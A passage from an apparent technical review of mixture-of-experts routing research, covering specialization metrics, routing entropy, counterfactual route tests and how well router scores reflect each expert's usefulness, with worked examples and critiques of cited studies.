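3. For each expert, it adds up the gradient vectors weighted by these probabilities, squares the length of the sum and divides by the expert's total probability. The score for the whole assignment is

$$A = \sum_k \frac{\big\|\sum_m p_{mk}\, g_m\big\|^2}{\sum_m p_{mk} + \epsilon}$$

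4. It subtracts a small multiple of A from the objective while holding the gradient vectors fixed. This extra term changes only the router, and the rest of the model learns from the task loss alone.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The squared length of a sum of similar vectors grows with the square of their number, so without the division, the score would favor routing everything to one expert.

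Li and colleagues illustrate the score with three gradients of length 1 and two experts. Gradients 1 and 2 are similar, with a dot product of 0.9, and gradient 3 has a dot product of 0.2 with each of them. If gradients 1 and 2 share an expert, that expert contributes (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/2 = 1.9 and the expert with gradient 3 contributes 1, for a score of 2.9. Pairing gradient 3 with either of the others gives a score of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.2)/2 + 1 = 2.2.

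The load is two to one in all three groupings, so load statistics can't distinguish them. An earlier method, Solving Token Gradient Conflict (STGC), can't distinguish them either, because it penalizes an assignment only when a gradient points against its expert's average gradient, and here no two gradients conflict.

Decisive routing also raises the score even when it brings no benefit. Two perpendicular gradients neither help nor hinder each other, but they score 2 if the router sends them to separate experts and only 1 if it splits each evenly between two experts.

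The experiments used five task mixtures, each with five to eight English text-classification tasks, and five random seeds. The models had eight experts, with four running at a time. When the team trained all of RoBERTa, an older language model, GAR raised average accuracy by 1.07 points over routing trained on the task loss alone, from 79.0 to 80.1 percent. When the team froze DeBERTa and Qwen3-1.7B and trained only small added experts, GAR gained 1.10 points. The table gives averages for the frozen models.

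| Routing method | Accuracy | Load variance | Gradient-mass purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 75.9% | 0.031 | 0.44 |
| Load penalty over each update | 75.6% | 0.010 | 0.44 |
| Load-balancing loss over each micro-batch | 75.7% | 0.008 | 0.44 |
| STGC | 74.4% | 0.001 | 0.42 |
| GAR | 77.0% | 0.015 | 0.56 |

The two load-balancing losses cut the load variance by more than two thirds but barely changed purity. An engineer who looked only at the load would have chosen STGC, which had the lowest accuracy in this table.

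GAR improved both purity and balance compared with the task loss alone, so either could explain its higher accuracy. Balance is an unlikely explanation here, because the load-balancing losses improved balance more but slightly reduced accuracy. Balance may matter more when only one expert runs per example. In that setting, routing concentrated on a single expert in 17 of 25 runs with the task loss alone, compared with one of 25 with GAR, so some of GAR's gain may have come from using more experts.

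Purity is not a reliable proxy for accuracy either. With the fully trained RoBERTa, CAGrad, a method that adjusts updates to reduce conflict between tasks, had higher average purity than GAR but an accuracy of only 78.2 percent. GAR also gained 0.93 points when DeBERTa was trained on one task at a time. Separating tasks can't explain that gain, because an expert that receives only one task has a purity of 1 by definition, but grouping similar examples within a task might. All of these results come from fine-tuning on classification, and GAR has not yet been tested in a large pretraining run.

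### A data mix with a known division

Ordinary training text has no agreed division into domains, so there is no correct routing to compare a router against. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *MoE Routing Testbed* by training small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Most of these languages have their own script, so a single token usually reveals its language. Each model had 32 experts, enough for four per language, and used four per token.

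Digits, punctuation and many names appear in every language. To separate these from domain-specific tokens, the team trained a classifier to predict the language from a single token. They counted a token as domain-specific only if the classifier identified its language correctly and confidently. They then built a reference router that sent each domain-specific token to the four experts for its language and let the model route the rest.

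The reference router had a lower validation loss than any learned router when about half the tokens counted as domain-specific. Some sorting by language therefore helped, but routing every token by its language produced the highest loss in the comparison.

Falke and colleagues call their measure of specialization routing purity. If n_i is the number of domain-specific tokens that expert i receives and n_{i,d} is the number of those in language d, then

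$$\text{Routing purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max_d n_{i,d}}{n_i}$$

An expert whose tokens are 70 percent Thai contributes 0.7 to the score. Random routing would score about one in eight, or 0.125, even with perfect balance. Unlike gradient-mass purity, this measure counts all tokens equally, regardless of how strongly each one trains the expert.

A separate measure, expert utilization, adds up the experts' loads, capping each at an even share. If 16 of the 32 experts divide all the tokens equally, utilization is 0.5.

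The team trained 98 configurations that differed in the balancing method, its strength and the number of sequences it balanced over. Each model had a single MoE layer and 270 million parameters, and was trained on about 10.5 billion tokens. When balancing was applied to one sequence at a time, stronger balancing raised utilization but lowered purity. Each sequence contained only one language, so spreading its tokens evenly sent that language to every expert. Balancing over more sequences reduced this conflict between utilization and purity.

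A score combining purity and utilization had a rank correlation of −0.80 with validation loss, so configurations that scored higher usually predicted text better. When the same 98 configurations were trained on Dolma3, a public mix of ordinary training text, their loss had a correlation of only −0.28 with the scores from the Wikipedia models. The configuration with the lowest Dolma3 loss did not have the best score.

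Falke and colleagues conclude that validation loss on an ordinary mix is too noisy at this size to show which routing is better. The mix has domains of unequal size and no clean boundaries, and small models may not train long enough for the differences to appear. But the correlation would also be weak if separating scripts had little to do with modeling ordinary text.

Their larger experiment gives some support to the first explanation. They trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of Dolma3, balancing over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Utilization was about 0.96 in every case, yet validation loss fell as the number of sequences rose, so equally balanced models can differ in quality. The improvement was largest on specialized text such as scientific papers and mathematics, as one would expect if the experts had specialized more. But the team didn't measure routing purity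 in these models, because it requires the labeled domains of the small testbed.

The relation between purity and loss also depended on how the training system handled overloaded experts. When the team capped each expert's load and dropped the excess tokens, the models with the lowest losses were instead those with strong balancing over short scopes and low purity. The harm from dropping tokens outweighed the benefit of specialization.

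### Different weights, similar outputs

Another approach is to compare the experts themselves. *Geometric Regularization in MoEs* (Kim, 2026) tested an orthogonality loss, an auxiliary loss meant to make experts' weights less alike. It treats each expert's weight matrix as a vector and penalizes the squared cosine similarity between every pair of vectors, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they lie along the same line. Kim applied the loss to a model with about 130 million parameters and eight experts in each of six layers, and also measured the overlap between the outputs of the two experts that ran on each token.

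| Strength of the penalty | Mean weight overlap | Mean output overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00054 | 0.572 |
| 0.001 | 0.00075 | 0.581 |
| 0.01 | 0.00116 | 0.577 |
| 0.1 | 0.00204 | 0.593 |
| 0.2 | 0.00278 | 0.564 |

The penalty was meant to reduce weight overlap but increased it, by 114 percent at a strength of 0.01 and to about five times its original value at 0.2. Kim suggests that the penalty interfered with normal training but does not establish how. Even so, the overlap remained tiny in absolute terms. Two random matrices of this size, with about a million entries each, would be almost perpendicular, so low weight overlap is poor evidence that experts have learned different functions.

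Output overlap stayed near 0.57 throughout. Across the seven strengths Kim tested, its correlation with weight overlap was −0.29 and not statistically significant (p = 0.52). Kim concludes that the two are largely independent, but seven points can't support a claim that strong, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.86 to 0.59. The size of the gap between output overlap and weight overlap is better evidence.

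A two-by-two example shows how such a gap can arise. Let one expert multiply its input by W₁ and another by W₂, where

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Written out as vectors, the matrices are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, −1), which have a dot product of zero. But for the input (1, 0), both experts output (1, 0). Perpendicular weights only require the products of matching entries to sum to zero over the whole matrix, and the inputs a model receives may use only part of that matrix. Real experts also contain nonlinear steps that can bring their outputs closer together.

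The penalty's effect on prediction varied by dataset, so a developer who tried only one could have concluded that it helped or that it hurt. Kim measured prediction by perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, for which lower is better. At a penalty strength of 0.001, perplexity rose from 5.94 to 6.00 on TinyStories, a set of simple stories, and fell from 3.76 to 3.73 on the WikiText-103 encyclopedia text. It also fell from 6.17 to 5.74 on the small Penn Treebank corpus, but perplexity there varied by about 1 between random seeds.

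### What routing entropy measures

Routing entropy describes how widely a router spreads its choices. For probabilities p_i over N experts, the normalized form is

$$H(p) = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

Normalized entropy is 0 if one expert has all the probability and 1 if every expert has the same amount. Papers differ in how they compute entropy over many tokens. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) computes the normalized entropy for each token and then averages the results. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) first averages the expert assignments over all tokens in a language and then computes the entropy of that average, without normalizing it. The order can change the result even with only two tokens and two experts.

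| Behavior | Token A | Token B | Average of the two entropies | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the tokens | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Undecided | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Collapsed | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Neither statistic alone identifies the router that separates the tokens. Its average entropy is the same as the collapsed router's, and the entropy of its average is the same as the undecided router's. Subtracting the first statistic from the second does identify it, since the difference is 1 for this router and 0 for the other two. But a router that picked an expert at random for each token and gave that expert all the probability would also have a large difference, so this measure doesn't show that the routing depends on anything useful in the text.

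Because of this ambiguity, researchers interpret routing entropy in opposite ways. Hua, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Input Domain Aware MoE* that specialized experts need low entropy on each token. They say the load-balancing loss pushes tokens toward the boundaries between experts, where small changes can send a token to a different expert. They illustrate the difference with router probabilities for a single input sequence, which is too little to establish how entropy relates to quality.

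In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, by contrast, low entropy on each input is a symptom of collapse. The cross-modal conditioning described earlier raised the normalized entropy from 0.24 to 0.54 without significantly changing accuracy.

Entropy can also stay nearly constant while other properties of the routing change. *Three Phases of Expert Routing* (Mouzouni, 2026) examined 20 checkpoints of OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer. Normalized entropy rose from 0.92 to 0.97 in the first 50,000 steps and then stayed between 0.97 and 0.98. Over the last two thirds of training, a fitted parameter for how strongly the routing favors balance fell from 26.6 to 8.5, while entropy fell only from 0.980 to 0.974.

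Mouzouni interprets this as the router trading some balance for better-suited experts. But the analysis estimates each expert's quality from the router's own scores, so it provides no independent evidence that the choices improved. It does show that an entropy close to 1 leaves little room for the statistic to register a change.

A routing statistic can't help you choose between designs that perform equally well. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained five variants of a router that compares tokens with learned reference points. Over 15 runs on WikiText-103, perplexity ranged from 33.93 to 34.72, a difference of about 0.02 in cross-entropy, and every pair of variants was statistically equivalent within one perplexity point. The models had about 80 million parameters and closely related routers, so the result doesn't rule out larger differences in bigger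 models or between less similar routers.

### The same few experts for every subject

If experts specialized by subject, questions about law and chemistry should go to different experts. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a small group of experts, which they call the Standing Committee, dominated in nearly every subject.

They divided MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, into nine domains and ran it through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They then averaged each expert's router weight within each domain. Candidates for the committee had to rank among the top k experts in more than 80 percent of domains. They kept the candidates that best combined a high average rank with little variation between domains.

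In a representative set of layers, committees of two to five experts received between 30 and 70.5 percent of the total routing weight. The highest share went to four of the 64 routed experts in a late layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The model's designers also included two shared experts, which run on every token, so that the routed experts could specialize.

An important limitation is that, by default, the method records routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words or punctuation whatever their subject. If the prompts tested here did, similar routing across domains would be unsurprising.

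The reported concentration looks much like the routing of one repeated token. Wang and colleagues measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 when a few receive all of it. If every prompt used the same k of N experts equally, the coefficient would be 1 − k/N, which is 0.875 for OLMoE, 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.938 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The measured values were 0.896, 0.921 and 0.947.

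Mouzouni's results for OLMoE are consistent with this. Normalized entropy in the finished model was 0.974 over a sample of 50 texts. If eight of the model's 64 experts had received all the weight, it could not have exceeded 0.5, computed either way. The two studies used different texts, but the strong concentration is probably specific to the tokens that Wang and colleagues measured rather than typical of the model's routing as a whole.

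To test whether the question format was responsible, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages. Small committees appeared again, with 12 to 66 percent of the routing weight, but their members were mostly different. Of the 14 layers with results for both kinds of text, the two committees shared exactly one expert in eight layers and none in six. That is more overlap than chance would produce with 64 experts, but far less than if a fixed group handled all text.

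The team also disabled the committee in one layer at a time. In three representative layers, this lowered MMLU accuracy from 39 percent to 12, 9 and 3 percent, and raised the share of unanswered questions from 3 percent to between 36 and 38 percent. The committee clearly mattered for answering these questions. But the team didn't test the effect of disabling other experts that the router used equally often, so the experiment can't show that the committee mattered more than any other heavily used group.

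An expert can be active in every domain and still be highly specialized. In a case study, Wang and colleagues found that words such as "the" and "which" repeatedly went to the same experts in the committee. An expert that handled only those words would be active in every domain because the words occur in all of them.

### Experts with several specialties

Evidence in *RouterInterp* suggests another reason why experts can look unspecialized, though the paper does not cite the Standing Committee finding. It proposes that each expert handles a collection of narrow, unrelated topics. One expert, for example, was active on C and C++ preprocessor directives and also on spices and herbs.

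To test this, the team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break the model's activations into features. For each expert, they selected the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They had a language model describe these features, then grouped all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single specialty, its features should fall into one cluster. Each expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average in GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for features chosen at random.

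The random figure is the more useful comparison because, with 50 clusters, even a coherent subject such as medicine might occupy several, so a count above 1 doesn't rule out broad specialties. The selection method may also have increased the count, because it assigned each feature to only one expert and so removed any that several experts shared. Still, the experts' features were much more varied than a single subject would suggest, though more closely related than a random collection.

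Broad labels can hide this kind of specialization. The team ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including code, scientific papers and legal text, through GPT-OSS-20B. Most experts received tokens from each source at close to that source's overall rate, while a few received far more than that from code or scientific papers. An expert with one narrow specialty in each of several sources would not receive unusually many tokens from any of them. It would also have low routing purity, even if it handled only a few topics.

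*RouterInterp* gives two reasons why training might produce such combinations. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Balancing over small batches may also spread one topic across many experts. This is consistent with Falke and colleagues, who found that purity fell when they balanced one sequence at a time.

A description of an expert is only a hypothesis, so *RouterInterp* tests whether it can predict which passages use the expert. A language model reads the description and judges whether it matches passages that were not used to write it. The F1 score is high only if the model identifies most of the passages that used the expert and raises few false alarms. Descriptions based on SAE features averaged 0.49 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.60 for OLMoE, while lists of the tokens that most often accompanied each expert scored 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. Predicting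 that every passage used the expert would score 0.26, so the token lists explained very little of the routing. The feature descriptions explained a substantial part of it but left much unexplained.

Even a perfect description of when the router selects an expert wouldn't show what the expert contributes. Two experts could receive tokens from different topics and apply nearly the same transformation, or receive tokens from similar topics and transform them differently. Routing statistics can't show how similar the transformations are, because they don't record what another expert would have done with the same token.

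## Testing router scores against each expert's effect on the prediction

Engineers often read a router score as an estimate of how useful an expert would be for a token. The router computes the score before any expert runs, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well training has fitted the router to the experts' effects. Testing this estimate requires running experts that the router did not select, or changing the weights of those it did, and measuring how the prediction changes.

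### How the loss changes a router score

In a layer with route S, the gate weights come from a softmax over the selected experts' scores. Raising the score of expert j raises its own gate weight and lowers the others:

$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial s_j} = g_i\big(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - g_j\big), \qquad i, j \in S$$

The layer's output y is the sum of the experts' outputs multiplied by their gate weights. Multiplying each derivative by E_i(x) and adding them up gives g_j(E_j(x) − y) as the change in y. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss:

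$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\, \nabla_y L \cdot \big(E_j(x) - y\big), & j \in S \\ 0, & j \notin S \end{cases}$$

Yoon and colleagues derive this result, as does *Router Drift Control* (2026). For a selected expert, the gradient depends on how the expert's output differs from the mixture and on whether moving in the direction of that difference lowers the loss. An unselected expert contributes nothing to the output, so a small change in its score does not affect the loss.

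Suppose three selected experts output the numbers 1, 2 and 4, with gate weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The mixture is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.9. Suppose the loss falls by one unit for every unit the mixture rises, so its derivative with respect to the mixture is −1. A fourth expert would have output 6, but the router did not select it.

| Expert | Output | Gate weight | Output minus mixture | Gradient of the loss |
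|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.9 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | +0.1 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.2 | +2.1 | −0.42 |
| 4 | 6 | not selected | | 0 |

Training moves each score against its gradient, so it lowers expert 1's score and raises expert 3's. Expert 4 would have helped more. If its score had given it half the weight of expert 3, running it in place of expert 1 would have raised the mixture from 1.9 to 3.3. But the gradient for expert 4's score is zero, and would still be zero if the expert's output were −6.

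The other three gradients always add up to zero in this kind of layer, so the loss on one token only redistributes the scores within the route. Expert 1's score may fall so far that expert 4 replaces it. Even then, expert 4 would run because it had the next-highest score, and the loss would depend on its output only after that.

This blind spot is limited because, as *Router Drift Control* points out, an expert can still receive gradients from other tokens. Since the score is a linear function of the token's vector, what the router learns about an expert on one token carries over to similar tokens. The router has the least information about an expert when a token is unlike any that the expert has processed.

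If the layer applies the softmax to all the experts and doesn't rescale the selected weights to sum to one, raising an unselected expert's score slightly lowers every selected weight. The gradient for that score is then −p_j ∇_y L · y, where p_j is the expert's router probability. This is usually not zero, but it doesn't include the expert's own output, so it gives the router no information about what that expert would have done. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes a straight-through method that passes an approximate gradient to every expert, which requires computing the outputs of the unselected ones.

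The load-balancing loss also reaches unselected experts, but its gradient depends only on expert loads and router probabilities, so it can send more tokens to an underused expert without any evidence about which tokens that expert would predict well. Yoon and colleagues find the same limitation in the other common balancing methods, including the bias correction.

*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) offers a more optimistic theoretical argument that the ordinary loss already steers the router toward the best expert. As soon as one expert has a slight advantage on a token, the gradient raises its score. The expert then trains on more tokens of that kind, and its advantage grows. The argument assumes that almost every token has a single best expert, and it concerns a soft mixture of experts. In a top-k layer, the mixture includes only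 the experts that ran, so the same reasoning implies only that scores should move toward the best of those experts, which may not be the best in the layer.

### Running the rejected routes

Yoon and colleagues tested the router's choices directly, using counterfactual routes in four trained models. The test works as follows:

1. The model solves problems from the hardest level of the MATH dataset. The researchers keep one solution per problem that reaches the correct answer.
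2. For a given token and layer, they take the 32 experts with the highest router scores, add random noise to the scores and select the top k. Repeating this gives 32 alternative routes, each with as many experts as the original.
3. They run each route with recalculated gate weights, leave the model's parameters unchanged, and record the probability of the token that actually came next in the solution.
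4. They average this probability over the 32 alternatives. A token is confident if the average is above 0.9, ambiguous if it is above 0.5 but no higher than 0.9, and fragile otherwise.
5. In each group, they count how often the router's own route ranked first among the 33 and measure how far its probability fell short of the best.

Each next token comes from a correct solution, which is some reason to want it to have a high probability. The table gives the results for the final layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

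| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's route ranked first | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability under the router's route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability under the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 |

The choice of route hardly mattered on confident tokens, where the router's route often ranked first, but on fragile tokens the best alternative route raised the probability of the next token by about half.

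The gap on fragile tokens was smaller in the first layer (11.4 points) and a middle layer (12.8 points). Yoon and colleagues say the gap is larger in the final layer because that layer's output feeds directly into the prediction, so no later expert can compensate for a poor choice. The final-layer gap was similar on other benchmarks, at 19.4 points on the AIME mathematics competition, 19.0 on HMMT and 21.2 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The AIME and HMMT figures came from only ten problems each.

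### Chance, hindsight and lucky tokens

Judging by the lower ranks, Qwen3's router doesn't seem to choose worse than chance, although its route ranks first only 0.8 percent of the time. A route picked at random from the 33 would rank first 3 percent of the time. The table compares fragile tokens in the final layers of all four models.

| | Ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | Gap to the best route |
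|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.0% | 15.2% | 30.3% | |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.8% | 10.5% | 36.7% | 20.4 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 23.7% | 44.8% | 11.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.6% | 5.1% | 26.2% | 24.9 points |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.4% | 27.8% | 59.0% | 20.8 points |

The routers in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS rarely selected the best route, but they selected a top-ten route more often than chance. This is probably because the alternatives all come from adding noise to the router's scores, which puts the router's own route in the middle of them. A route in the middle will usually give a result that is neither the best nor the worst, so rarely selecting the best route is weak evidence that the router chooses badly.

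Yoon and colleagues describe the router as uninformative on fragile tokens. This fits Qwen3 but is too negative for OLMoE, whose router did about twice as well as chance at every cutoff. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's router may be worse than uninformative, since it fell below chance at all three cutoffs. Even on confident tokens, its route ranked first only 4.6 percent of the time.

The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because it compares one route with the best of many. If 33 routes were equally good on average, and their probabilities varied from token to token in a roughly normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of the 33 would exceed the average by about 21 points. A router no better or worse than the alternatives would then show nearly the same gap as Qwen3's. A better measure of routing quality is the difference in probability between the router's route and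 the average alternative. Yoon and colleagues found that these two probabilities stayed close at every level of difficulty, which supports their conclusion better than the 20.4-point gap does.

The test also uses the next token to pick the best route, and no router has that information. Suppose "so" and "thus" would work equally well at some point in a proof. Some routes will make "so" more likely, and others "thus". If the solution happened to contain "so", the routes that made it more likely will look better, although none of them would have improved the reasoning. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem: the actual token may have been a lucky sample, in which case the test overstates the room for improvement. This is most likely on fragile tokens, where the model gave the actual token a fairly low probability.

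Two results suggest that hindsight doesn't fully explain why other routes can beat the learned router's choices. When Yoon and colleagues retrained only the final layer's router on better routes, both models they tested did slightly better on separate competition problems. In a small-scale language experiment by Falke and colleagues, a reference router that assigned experts without knowing the next token beat the learned routers.

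The test draws all its alternatives from the 32 highest-scored experts. Qwen3 has 128 experts per layer, so the test leaves out three quarters of them. It can show that the router misranks experts that narrowly missed selection, but not that it overlooked a useful expert it scored far lower. GPT-OSS has only 32 experts per layer, so the test covers them all.

### Router choices are still far better than random ones

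Router scores still carry useful information about which experts to run and how to weight them. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, compared four ways of running eight of the 256 experts per layer in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With the router's usual choices and weights, perplexity on encyclopedia text was 6.64. Keeping the choices but giving all eight experts equal weight raised it to 9.95. Sampling experts from the router's probabilities, instead of taking the top eight, raised it to 27.22, and choosing experts at random raised it to 117.39. The four methods ranked in the same order on computer code.

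Chen and Yao sampled very different experts from Yoon and colleagues, which may explain why their results for sampled experts seem to conflict. Yoon and colleagues found that noisy routes did about as well as the router's own on the tokens that mattered, but they altered one layer for one token and stayed within the top 32 experts. Chen and Yao sampled from all 256. In Qwen3.6, the top eight experts hold only 18 percent of the router's probability on average, so most of such a sample will come from far down the ranking. Chen and Yao also averaged over all tokens and changed the routing rule throughout the model, which lets errors build up from layer to layer.

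Both findings can therefore be true. A high router score is good evidence that an expert is a better choice than one picked at random, but the scores are much less reliable for ranking the high-scoring experts against each other.

### Are the selected experts weighted well?

The router also uses its scores to decide how much each selected expert contributes. *Beyond Routing* (Li, 2026) tested this weighting separately from expert selection by keeping the route fixed. In four layers of OLMoE, Li took the eight experts that had run on a token and gave their combined gate weight to each one in turn. By this measure, the most useful expert was the one that produced the lowest cross-entropy on the text that followed. Li ran each alternative separately because batching them can change the rounding enough to affect such small differences.

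The expert with the highest router score was the most useful in 22 of 128 cases (17.2 percent). About 16 (12.5 percent) would be expected by chance, so the difference could easily be accidental. The average rank correlation between router scores and usefulness was 0.03, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

Li repeated the test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which selects six experts per token. The top-scored expert was the most useful in 3 of 24 cases (12.5 percent) on WikiText and 4 of 24 (16.7 percent) on C4, a collection of web text, compared with 16.7 percent by chance. With so few cases, these results are consistent with either a useless ranking or a modestly useful one.

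Better weights could have lowered the loss only slightly. Choosing the best of the eight experts with hindsight lowered OLMoE's cross-entropy by 0.020, and allowing more weightings, including equal weights and blends, increased the gain only to 0.022. Applying a single rule to every token made the loss slightly worse, so any improvement would have to come from adjusting the weights token by token.

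A gradient predicted usefulness much better than the router score did. For each selected expert, Li calculated how much the loss should fall if the layer's output moved toward that expert's output:

$$-\nabla_y L \cdot \big(E_j(x) - y\big)$$

This estimate had a rank correlation of 0.595 with measured usefulness and identified the best expert in 50.4 percent of cases. It is also the main factor in the router-score gradient derived above, apart from the sign and the gate weight. Training therefore computes a fairly good estimate of each selected expert's value on every token, but the calculation requires the text that the model is trying to predict, and the router has to choose experts before that text is available.

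Li trained several small networks to predict the gradient estimate from information available in advance. None of them generalized, and the best rank correlation was 0.089. A different module, which reweights the experts using their outputs, did lower the loss when Li trained it directly on next-token prediction. The information in the model can therefore be used to improve the weights somewhat, but there is no simple way to predict from it which expert will turn out to be best.

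### Why a good router could still show no correlation

A correlation near zero sounds like a failure of training, but a well-trained router could produce one too. Suppose that higher-scored experts generally deserved even more weight than they had. Multiplying all the scores by 1.01 would shift weight toward them and lower the loss. The router can make that change simply by scaling up its own parameters, so training should already have made it. In symbols, the effect of multiplying the scores by a factor τ is

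$$\frac{dL}{d\tau}\bigg|_{\tau=1} = \sum_{j \in S} s_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \sum_{j \in S} g_j\, s_j\, \nabla_y L \cdot \big(E_j(x) - y\big)$$

The right-hand side measures how the scores vary with the gains still available from shifting a little weight, weighting each expert by its gate weight. Apart from the influence of the auxiliary losses, training pushes the average of this quantity over all tokens toward zero. If training succeeds, the scores are on average unrelated to those gains, because the router has already used any information the scores contained about them.

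Li's test moves all the weight instead of a little, so the argument doesn't apply to it exactly. But the gradient estimate, which assumes small changes, predicted much of the result, so the argument should still partly apply. Li also made OLMoE's weights more extreme, one layer at a time, and this raised cross-entropy by 0.024. Equal weights lowered it by 0.014. On this text, then, giving the higher-scored experts more weight didn't improve predictions, and they may already have had slightly too much.

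Whether the weights are useful at all seems to vary. In Chen and Yao's experiment, equal weights raised perplexity by about half (an increase of 0.40 in cross-entropy). This result disagrees with Li's, which could be because Chen and Yao used a different model or because they equalized the weights throughout it.

In a third test, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed experts instead of reweighting them. For *From Observation to Intervention*, they removed the active expert with the highest gate weight, and separately the one with the lowest, at 200 token positions in each of five layers. If the weights reflect importance, removing the highest-weighted expert should do more damage. It reliably did more damage only in the last layer of OLMoE, where the average difference was 0.23 standard deviations. There was no reliable difference in OLMoE's other layers or anywhere in Qwen1.5-MoE and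 DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

The one positive result is only modest evidence that router scores reflect each expert's usefulness. Removing an expert with a larger gate weight takes more out of the layer's output, so it should tend to do more damage even if the weights were arbitrary. The negative results are also limited, because many experts in the early layers barely affected the loss, and a test can't rank them reliably when almost any of them could be removed. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of OLMoE's eight active experts from one layer at a time, the loss rose by less than 0.083 on average in the first ten layers and by 0.431 in the last layer.

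Router scores can also overstate or understate an individual expert's effect on the prediction. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) found that some experts the router selected in Qwen1.5-MoE made predictions worse. *Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026) describes experts that receive low scores on some tokens but are critical on other, harder ones. It identifies them by removing an expert, sharing its routing weight among the rest and measuring the rise in loss.

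### Effects that pass through later routers

Gradients take less compute than running every alternative, but they can miss part of an expert's effect. Replacing an expert in one layer changes the input to later layers, whose routers may then select different experts. The output can jump at each switch, and a derivative taken on either side doesn't include the jump.

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced active experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B at the last token of a multiple-choice question and measured how the model's preference between two answers changed. On a panel of 24 questions, gradient-based predictions of this change in Qwen3.6 had an average error of 0.055 logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates token probabilities. When the team forced later layers to keep their original experts, the error fell to 0.0002.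 The replacements still had 91 percent of their usual effect, so the error did not fall merely because there was less to predict. The pattern was the same in Gemma4.

Taking twenty gradient samples instead of five made almost no difference to the error, but adding an estimate of the later switches reduced it by 60 to 63 percent on three sets of questions for Qwen3.6 and by 22 to 47 percent for Gemma4. For someone checking a limited number of experts, running the altered model directly is exact and currently takes less compute than this method.

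The experiment also shows that testing one replacement at a time can be a poor guide to the effects of combinations. Xu and colleagues added up the measured effects of single replacements to predict which combinations would have the largest effects, but on Qwen3.6 this recovered only 69 percent of the true top five. Yoon and colleagues changed the route in one layer at a time, so their gaps in different layers can't simply be added together.

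### Strong responses and useful ones

There is evidence on the other side that router scores do reflect what happens inside the experts. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* traces the connection to the way both components learn. Each expert has its own vector r_i in the router, and its score is the dot product of r_i with the token's vector x. When a token runs through the expert, the gradients are

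$$\nabla_{r_i} L = \gamma_i\, x, \qquad \nabla_{w_{i,k}} L = \delta_{i,k}\, x$$

where w_{i,k} is a row of the expert's input weights, and γ and δ are ordinary numbers that depend on the loss. Both gradients lie along x. Over many steps, the router vector and the expert's input weights accumulate weighted sums of the same tokens. A new token that resembles those tokens should therefore receive a high score and also produce a strong response in the expert. The paper calls this relationship geometric coupling. The derivation makes it plausible but not inevitable, because the weights on each token can differ and the usual optimizer, AdamW, also changes the direction of the updates.

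To test the prediction, the researchers ran 1,000 Wikipedia titles through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. They measured an expert's response to a token as the length of the vectors that its two input matrices produce from that token. In all three models, selected experts with higher router scores tended to have stronger responses.

The link between router scores and expert responses was less consistent between selected and unselected experts than among the selected ones. In OLMoE, selected experts responded more strongly than unselected experts for both matrices in every layer. In Qwen3, this held for one matrix in all 48 layers but for the other in only 13. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average difference for one matrix was close to zero.

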